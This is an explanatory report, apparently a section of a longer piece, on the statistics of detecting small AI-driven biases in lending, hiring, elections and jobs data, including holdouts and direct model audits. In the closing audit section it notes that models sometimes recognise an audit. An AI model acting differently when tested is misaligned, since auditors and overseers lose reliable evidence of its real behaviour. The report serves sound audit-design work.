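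A growing effect would be easier to detect. If the unemployment gap widened by 0.1 points every year, fitting a trend to equally noisy data would reveal it after about 15 years, when the gap had reached 1.5 points (arithmetic).

In July 2026 McCrory still thought that AI's disruption of the labour market had not shown up, according to Fortune (2026). On this comparison, he could expect much the same data whether the true effect was zero or 0.2 points.

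Past changes in the labour market suggest that even large effects can stay in dispute for a long time. Massenkoff and McCrory note that economists still debate how many American jobs were lost to trade with China, and that studies of industrial robots reach opposite conclusions about employment. An earlier prediction of which jobs companies would move abroad classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of them had grown healthily. Massenkoff and McCrory expect AI's effects to be less like the pandemic's, which raised unemployment within weeks, and possibly more like those of the internet or Chinese trade.

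### A national vote share

Suppose that the AI systems voters consult about candidates shifted the vote by one point towards the same party at every American presidential election. The one point is an assumption for the calculation, not an estimate of any system's effect. A shift of that size towards the Republicans would have reversed the popular-vote lead in 2000, and one towards the Democrats would have reversed it in 2024, although the Electoral College decides who wins.

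The natural measure is the two-party share, the Democratic percentage of the combined Democratic and Republican vote. Its standard deviation, calculated from the vote totals, was 5.3 points over the 20 elections from 1948 to 2024 and 1.75 points over the seven from 2000 on. The choice of period matters a great deal because the country has recently been more evenly divided.

Forecasts can remove some of the noise. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood compared two kinds of forecast in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (2024). Forecasts based on "fundamentals" use the state of the economy and the record of the party in power. From 1992 to 2020, the average of these forecasts typically missed the two-party share by 2.6 points (calculated from their errors). The table shows how many elections it would take to detect the one-point shift with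 each measure of noise, assuming elections are independent.

| Measure of the noise | Standard deviation | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party share, 1948–2024 | 5.3 points | 310 | 1,240 |
| Error of fundamentals forecasts, 1992–2020 | 2.6 points | 72 | 290 |
| Two-party share, 2000–2024 | 1.75 points | 33 | 130 |

The standard deviations in the two lower rows are estimated from only eight and seven elections. Each could easily be a quarter too high or too low, which would change the wait by about half. The last row also assumes that the share before the shift is known exactly. If it were estimated from only the seven elections since 2000, the smallest shift the test could detect with 90% power would be 2.2 points, however many elections followed (arithmetic).

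Polls can't remove the noise in the same way, even though the final poll-based forecasts from 2008 to 2020 were about as accurate as the fundamentals forecasts, with average errors of 0.9 and 1.0 points. People answer pollsters after the AI system has influenced them, so the shift would appear in both the polls and the result. Subtracting the polls from the result would therefore remove the effect along with the noise.

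State results add less information than the same number of independent results would, because polling errors and campaign effects tend to be similar across states in the same year. Grimmer and colleagues derive the same two-part variance that applies to lenders and other clusters. If we assume that the errors in any two states have a correlation of 0.5, 51 state results carry about as much information as two independent ones. County and precinct results would add even less, since neighbouring places are more alike.

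Telling a good election forecaster from a bad one can take many decades. A forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone guessing by coin flip. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time would need 559 elections, or 2,236 years. This standard is lenient because the better forecaster only has to be ahead, not ahead by a statistically significant margin. A test at the 5% level with 90% power would need about four times as many elections (own calculation).

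Grimmer and colleagues also simulated a forecaster with perfect knowledge of every state's chances and compared it with real forecasts from 2020. It took 68 to 88 years to separate this forecaster from three rivals when they were scored on the accuracy of their state probabilities. When they were scored on the average error in predicted Electoral College votes, it took 176 years for one rival, 2,612 for another and more than 4,000 for the third. All of these simulations held the conditions of 2020 fixed. Grimmer and colleagues point out that real conditions change, so the true waits are longer.

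### A smaller bias can do more total damage

A small bias affects fewer decisions each year than a large one, but it also lasts longer before anyone finds it, and the second effect is the stronger one. The detection time T for a step falls with the square of its size δ, and the total effect by then is the size of the step multiplied by the time:

δ × T = 3.3² × (σ²/δ) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The number of decisions a bias changes before detection is proportional to σ²/δ, so halving the bias doubles that number and doubling the noise quadruples it. The table assumes 10 million decisions a year, monthly noise of 2 points and φ = 0.5.

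| Bias | Decisions changed a year | Years until detection | Decisions changed before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 200,000 | 2.7 | 540,000 |
| 1 point | 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 million |
| 0.4 points | 40,000 | 68 | 2.7 million |
| 0.2 points | 20,000 | 272 | 5.4 million |

A slower ramp also has a larger total effect before detection, but the relationship is weaker. A ramp that grows by ω a year has a total effect of ½ωT² after T years, and the detection time T is proportional to (σ/ω)^(2/3). The total is therefore proportional to σ^(4/3)/ω^(1/3), so halving the ramp raises it by only 26%. With the same assumptions as in the table, a ramp of 1 point a decade changes 2.7 million decisions before detection, and a ramp of 0.2 points a decade changes 4.7 million. The difference is smaller because even a slow ramp keeps growing, and the 0.2-point ramp has reached 1.4 points by the time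 it is detected.

These totals count every changed decision equally, including those made centuries from now. Someone who cares mainly about how many people the bias harms each year would still worry more about the larger bias. The totals also rest on the assumptions that the investigator has only the outcome series as evidence and that the bias never stops. The second assumption is badly wrong for AI systems.

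### Gradual adoption

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join. Suppose adoption takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%, and the bias is proportional to adoption. An investigator who knows the adoption curve can give the early months little weight. Detection would then come roughly two years later than if the full bias had appeared all at once on the date when half the users had adopted (own calculation).

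With φ = 0.5, a bias that grows with adoption to 0.5σ takes 18 years to detect after adoption passes 10%, compared with 11 years if the full bias appears at once. For a bias that grows to 0.1σ, the wait is 280 years instead of 272. Gradual adoption therefore makes a larger proportional difference when the bias is large. At 1σ, it more than triples the wait, from 2.7 to 9.4 years.

An S-curve also makes early null results less informative. Massenkoff and McCrory found that observed use of Claude covered 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while language models were rated as able to do 94%. If a bias grows with use, its effect in those jobs may be only about a third of its eventual size, and an effect a third as large takes nine times as much data to detect. The 33% counts only Claude, so the share of these tasks done with any AI could be a good deal higher.

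### Outcomes that shift for other reasons

An unrelated jump in the outcome, like the changes of instrument described earlier, can increase the time needed to detect a ramp by more than half. Weatherhead and colleagues add that knowing the date of the jump, rather than having to estimate it, makes little difference to the precision.

A jump from another cause makes a step even harder to detect. Suppose a lender adopts a biased system, and five years later a recession changes its approval rate by an unknown amount. Data from after the recession can only give a more precise estimate of the two effects combined, not of how much is due to the bias. After adoption, then, only the five years before the recession help to detect the bias. With φ = 0.5, the smallest step detectable in 60 months is 0.74σ, and a smaller bias will not show in this series however long it runs (arithmetic).

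The mortgage market had such a break recently. Applications to American lenders fell from 26.2 million in 2021 to 13.5 million in 2025, and refinancing applications fell by about two thirds when interest rates rose. The mix of lenders also changed, with banks' share of home-purchase loans falling from 42.5% in 2018 to 30.1% in 2025. A lender that had introduced a new scoring system in early 2022 would have had less than a year of undisturbed records, and perhaps only a few months. A comparison group helps if the disturbance affects both groups equally, but a rise in interest rates may not.

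The effects of a volcanic eruption weaken over a few years, so the jump model that Weatherhead and colleagues use does not fit them. A recession is probably more like an eruption than like a new instrument. If the analyst can describe how such a disturbance fades, later records become useful again.

### Models that change before the bias emerges

Companies replace AI models well before most of these waiting times would end, and a bias can disappear with the old model. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. GPT-4o-mini, released 14 months later, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. By March 2026, GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

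If a company had switched to each model on the day of its release, its average gap from May 2023 to March 2026 would have been 0.5 points in favour of White names (arithmetic). That is about a quarter the size of the original bias, so detecting it would take about 17 times as much data, and an analysis of the whole period together would not show that the bias had reversed. Real companies switch later and at different times, which would make the pattern even harder to see.

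A bias that lasts 14 months can emerge from a monthly total only if it is large, at least 1.5σ with φ = 0.5 and at least 0.9σ even with independent months. Individual records can reveal a much smaller bias. In 14 months the large lender above would collect about 490,000 applications, enough to find a gap of about 0.4 points if nothing else changed the gap (arithmetic).

After a company replaces a model, the old version makes no more real decisions to study. The only evidence is in the existing records, which are useful only if they show which version made each decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists changes between model versions among the problems with using language models in hiring. The issue could soon matter in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is used by most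 of the largest American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If a tool's behaviour has changed over the years, an audit of the current version is weak evidence of how the tool treated someone who applied in 2023.

How much replacing models limits the damage depends on whether successive models have related biases. If each new model were biased in a random direction, the biases would partly cancel over the years, like noise, and the long-run total would barely change. The people rejected by one model would still gain nothing from the opposite bias of the next.

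Gao's results only partly fit this picture, because the direction of the bias reversed once and all 13 later models then leaned the same way. The models that favoured Black names more also tended to favour women more. Gao and colleagues suspect that both leanings come from how companies now train their models. If so, a company can replace its model every year and keep much the same bias. How long the bias lasts would then depend on the lifetime of the training method, which could be much longer than a model's.

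The lifetime of the bias also puts a limit on the damage. A bias that ends after L months changes the most decisions if it is just small enough to escape detection until then. A larger one is found sooner, and a smaller one changes fewer decisions in the same time. The most damaging size is

δ = 3.3σ × √((1 + φ)/((1 − φ)L))

With the 10 million decisions a year and 2 points of noise assumed above, a bias that lasts two years changes the most decisions, about 470,000, if its size is 2.3 points. If it lasts ten years, the worst size is about 1 point, which changes about a million decisions. A bias of 0.2 points would change 200,000 decisions in ten years, but 5.4 million if it continued until someone could detect it (arithmetic).

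## What makes a small bias detectable sooner?

The time needed to detect a step change depends on the noise, the size of the shift and the autocorrelation, and an investigator can make all three more favorable. Halving the noise or doubling the measured shift cuts the wait to a quarter. The 0.2-point fall in a national approval rate would take 272 years to detect with monthly noise of 2 points and an autocorrelation of φ = 0.5. A better comparison or a better choice of what to measure can shorten that to a few years.

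### Comparing with places that have not adopted

Interest rates, the economy and the season move the approval rates of all lenders together. An investigator can remove this shared noise by subtracting the approval rate of lenders that don't use the system from the rate of lenders that do. If both series have standard deviation σ and their monthly values have correlation r, the difference between them has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − r)).

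At r = 0.9, the noise falls from 2 points to 0.9 and the wait from 272 years to 54. At r = 0.99, the wait is 5.4 years. Below r = 0.5, subtracting increases the noise, because the comparison group adds more noise than it removes. In that case, subtracting only a fraction of the comparison group's movements works better. The best fraction here is r, and subtracting it multiplies the wait by 1 − r², which gives 204 years at r = 0.5 (arithmetic).

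Comparing the two groups works only if their outcomes would have moved in parallel without the system. Firms that adopt early are often larger or better run than the others, so a recession may affect them differently.

### Using different adoption dates

Firms rarely adopt a system on the same day. If one lender adopts in January and another in June, the second serves as a comparison for the first until June. An outside event in March affects both at once, but the system's effect should appear at each lender's own adoption date.

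*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) tested ways of using such dates on 5,000 simulated software teams, each with eight developers and a year of data. About 30% of the teams never adopted AI tools, and the others started in week 16, 24 or 32. The simulation also ran every adopting team again with the same random events but without AI, which gives the true effect. AI raised the change failure rate, the share of software releases that fail and need an immediate fix, by 4.14 percentage points on average.

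| Method | Estimated rise in the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Adopters only, before and after | 4.53 points |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 points |
| Each group of adopters against teams that never adopted | 4.33 points |

The before-and-after comparison overestimated the effect because failure rates were rising in all teams anyway. Two-way fixed effects, a common method, removes each team's average and each period's average and attributes the remaining difference to adoption. It uses teams that have already adopted as comparisons for later adopters. If the effect on the early adopters is still growing, the method subtracts some of that growth from the estimate. Only the third method, which the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021, gave a 95% interval that included the true effect.

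Alenezi then drew smaller samples of teams to see how many the third method needs. Twelve teams gave at least 98% power to detect the effect on deployment frequency, a rise of about a fifth in the number of releases. Detecting the 4-point rise in the failure rate with 89% power took about 48 teams. Testing whether that rise was smaller in teams with better engineering practices had 61% power with 192 teams and 91% with 384.

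One team can't provide this much information. The weaker type of team in the simulation made 3.6 releases a week, and 23.5% of them failed. With half a year of data on each side of adoption, such a team could reliably detect only a change of about 17 percentage points or more, four times the real effect (arithmetic). Alenezi notes that before-and-after studies of single teams still dominate the literature. The most complete one reports that the failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%, but it covers only 42 changes over two sprints (short work periods). If each sprint had 21 changes, the improvement amounts to about one fewer failure.

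These sample sizes are optimistic because the simulation assumes error-free records and adoption dates unrelated to how good a team is. None of its figures for AI's effects on software work comes from direct measurement. The number of teams needed is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if a bias shifted the failure rate by 0.5 points instead of 4.14, the same method would need about 3,300 teams.

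### Adjusting for earlier outcomes

Some of the noise in an experiment comes from differences between people that were there before it began. A technique called CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data) removes the part that earlier data can predict. If the people who used a new version of a website were already heavier users than the rest, the analyst lowers their average accordingly:

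adjusted average = average outcome − θ × (the group's earlier average − everyone's earlier average)

The best θ is the covariance of the earlier and later outcomes divided by the variance of the earlier ones. With that θ, the variance falls to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is now the correlation between a person's earlier and later outcomes. The adjustment does not bias the result, because the experiment can't have affected outcomes that came before it.

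*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reported that CUPED cut the variance by about 50% on the search engine Bing, so the same test needs half the users or half the time. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

CUPED is still the industry benchmark, according to *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). But its simplest version, which uses one θ for everyone, can increase the noise if the change being tested affects some people more than others. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, this version more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. Estimating θ separately for each group avoids this.

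Loan applicants usually have no earlier outcomes at the same lender, so an investigator would have to adjust for other information from before the decision, such as income and debts. If this information explained 30% of the variance in approvals, the large mortgage lender described earlier would need 3.5 years instead of five to detect a 0.2-point bias. This calculation leaves out outside influences on the gap. The information must not come from the biased system. Adjusting for a credit score that the same model produced, for example, would remove part of the bias along with the noise.

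*From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) shows that data collected during the experiment can reduce the variance much further. These data carry the same risk, so they are safe to use only if the system leaves them almost unchanged.

### Measuring where the shift is larger

The 2-point bias shifted the national rate by 0.2 points because it applied to 20% of decisions and half of it passed through. Measuring closer to the decision avoids this dilution. Every row of the table uses monthly noise of 2 points, φ = 0.5 and a known earlier approval rate.

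| What the investigator measures | Shift | Years to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate for all applications | 0.2 points | 272 |
| Approval rate where lenders consulted the system | 1 point | 11 |
| Approval rate in the system's own recommendations | 2 points | 2.7 |

The second row detects the bias 25 times as fast as the first only if the noise comes from influences that affect all applications together. If the noise comes from chance in individual decisions, using a fifth of the applications increases it, and detection is only five times as fast. Lenders may also consult the system mainly for difficult cases, which would make those applications different from the rest even without any bias. The last row measures only what the system recommends, and biased recommendations could be harmless if loan officers ignored them.

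Looking at the most exposed people has the same advantage. In the American payroll data, the shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations was large but would hardly have shown in total employment. But the investigator should choose the group before looking at the results. If the tests are independent, someone who tests 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for the 20 tests requires about 75% more data to keep the same power (arithmetic).

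### Looking for an expected pattern

A bias may shift several outcomes at once, and the fingerprint method from climate research can combine them. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the models that favoured Black names more also tended to favour women more. If employers used these models, the race and gender gaps in hiring might move together, mostly at employers that reject applicants without human review, and might jump when the vendor replaces the model. Nobody has shown this pattern in real hiring data, so this prediction is a guess.

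Suppose a bias shifts four measures by 0.2σ each, and their noise is independent. At φ = 0.5, detecting the bias in any one measure takes 68 years. Adding the four together doubles the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.4 and cuts the detection time to 17 years.

If the expected pattern is partly wrong, much of this gain disappears. With one of the four directions wrong, the ratio falls back to 0.2 and the wait returns to 68 years, the same as with a single measure. With two wrong, the shifts cancel and the combined score can never detect the bias. If all four are wrong, the score is just as large but has the opposite sign, so an ordinary two-sided test still detects the bias. An investigator who is unsure of the directions can test whether the four measures have moved in any combination of directions, which takes about 25 years instead of 17 (all arithmetic).

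The pattern is easy to get wrong. An investigator who based it on GPT-3.5-turbo would have had the wrong direction for every later model in Gao's audit. The safest source is an audit of the model version that employers are using. Even then, a significant score would not prove that the model caused the change, because a new diversity policy could move both gaps in the same way.

### Keeping some decisions free of the system

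An organisation can create its own comparison group, called a holdout, by deciding a random share of cases without the system. Influences that both groups share then cancel out when the groups are compared.

Suppose an organisation receives N applications a year and approves 10% of them, and the system lowers this to 9.5%. To detect the 0.5-point bias within a year with 90% power, the number of held-out applications, H, must satisfy

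3.3² × [0.09/H + 0.086/(N − H)] = 0.005²

The 0.09 and 0.086 are the variances of a single decision without and with the system. The solutions are arithmetic:

| Applications a year | Holdout needed | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 52,600 | 26% |
| 1 million | 40,800 | 4.1% |
| 10 million | 39,400 | 0.4% |

The number of applications that must be held out hardly changes once the volume is large, because the smaller group limits the test. Below about 153,000 applications a year, even a 50% holdout isn't enough. A smaller bias also requires a much larger holdout. At a million applications a year, detecting a bias of 0.2 points instead of 0.5 means holding out about 42% of them. If the bias affects only one group of applicants, these figures refer to that group's applications alone.

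*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes holdouts for a related problem in medicine. A risk score leads doctors to treat the patients it rates as high-risk, so fewer of them fall ill. If researchers then update the score with those patients' outcomes, the new score underestimates the risk. Researchers can avoid this by updating the score with outcomes from a holdout group of patients treated without it. However, those patients lose the score's benefits.

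For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the researchers found that a holdout of about 10,300 of 400,000 pregnancies over five years (2.6%) would give the fewest expected cases overall. That size is best for updating the score but too small to evaluate it well, because it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.5 percentage points in the rate of pre-eclampsia, while the score's expected benefit is only 0.2 to 0.3 points (calculated from the published figures).

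Although holding people out looks unfair to them, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout confines the harm from poor predictions to a few people, whereas every alternative spreads it over everyone. They accept that holdouts can't be used where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the score. In lending, the harm is probably easier to bear. If each of the 40,800 held-out applications took a loan officer an extra half hour, the work would occupy about 11 full-time employees. A 0.5-point bias in the other 959,200 applications would mean about 4,800 fewer approvals a year. Both results are arithmetic, and the half hour is an assumption.

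Staff can also spoil a holdout if they learn the system's habits and apply them to held-out cases. If 30% of the bias carries over to the held-out decisions, the measured difference shrinks by 30% and the test needs about twice as much data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that each member of staff handle either only held-out cases or only the others, but this makes each member of staff a cluster. With 1,000 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.01 between one officer's decisions, the variance rises 11-fold. Even holding out half of a million applications would then no longer reveal the 0.5-point bias (arithmetic).

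Random holdouts also don't measure effects that reach everyone. If a screening tool changes how people write their applications, or if rejected applicants turn to other employers, the held-out cases change too. Where the number of jobs is fixed, a job the system denies to one applicant may go to someone in the holdout, which makes the bias look larger than it is.

An organisation that can't split its cases can switch the system on and off in alternate months. Slow drifts then affect both kinds of month about equally, so autocorrelation no longer lengthens the wait. With φ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5σ takes 58 months to detect, compared with 523 months if the system is off for the first half of that time and on for the second (arithmetic). Reversing the order every year prevents the system from always running in the same calendar months.

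All these comparisons become harder as adoption spreads. Once every lender uses the system, there are no adoption dates left to compare and no lenders without it. If a few countries or firms still avoid it, they may be unusual in other ways, and an investigator can hardly estimate the noise from so few clusters. An organisation can still run a holdout, but by then it may have lost the staff who could decide without the system.

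### Records to keep before and after adoption

Saving a baseline before adoption takes the organisation little effort, but nobody can collect one afterwards. It should include both the outcomes and the information applicants supplied, so that an investigator can later adjust for changes in who applies.

After adopting the system, the organisation should record for every decision which model version it used, what instructions the model had, what the model recommended and what the person finally decided. If the records mislabel 10% of the decisions made with the system as made without it, and 10% of the others as made with it, the apparent bias shrinks by a fifth and a test needs 56% more data to detect it. If they mislabel 25% of each group, the test needs four times as much data (calculated).

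Alenezi's protocol for studying real software teams also recommends defining the adoption date in advance, for example as the first week in which AI contributes to more than 10% of code changes, and reporting the numerator and denominator of every rate. In the simulation, AI agents that automated testing, releases and repairs lowered the weaker team's failure rate from 23.5% to 16.7%, but the number of failed releases a week fell by only 5%. The rate fell mostly because the team made more and smaller releases. Similarly, a lender's approval rate could stay the same while a biased system discouraged some people from applying.

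National statistics lack most of these records. In August 2026, acting US labor secretary Keith Sonderling said that "the government does not have the data" on how AI affects jobs, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). His department had arranged for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon to share data on how businesses use AI. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes that a planned research hub in the department collect data and analyse the effects frequently. Usage data could show when different industries adopted AI, which a staggered comparison needs, but the companies supplying the data also sell the systems under study.

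### Testing the model directly

An auditor with access to the model can test it for bias without waiting for outcomes. Based on Gao's results for GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a bias of 0.2 points would take about 116,000 pairs of résumés (arithmetic). The auditor can create the pairs and run the test before anyone uses the model, then repeat it for every new version. For most suspected biases in individual decisions, testing the model directly is a better place to start than tracking outcomes.

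An auditor's test may not match actual use, however. Employers write their own instructions, and their applicants may include more borderline cases than the auditor's set. Models sometimes recognise an audit, as Vohra and Ravikiran found. A test also finds only the biases it covers, so a test of names won't reveal a preference for applications that a language model wrote. Testing the model alone also doesn't show what people do with its answers.

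Good records solve part of this problem. The auditor can take real applications from the log, change one detail in each and submit them to the same model version with the same instructions. The test cases then have the same mix of strong, weak and borderline applicants as actual use, though a lender would have to protect the applicants' privacy.

A holdout can then show how much of the bias reaches the final decisions. The holdout of 40,800 applications measures the system's effect on approvals with a standard error of about 0.15 points. If the audit finds a 2-point bias and the holdout shows a 1-point effect, about 50% of the bias is getting through, give or take 8 percentage points (arithmetic). If the holdout shows no effect, the loan officers are probably correcting the bias, and the lender should be careful about removing them.
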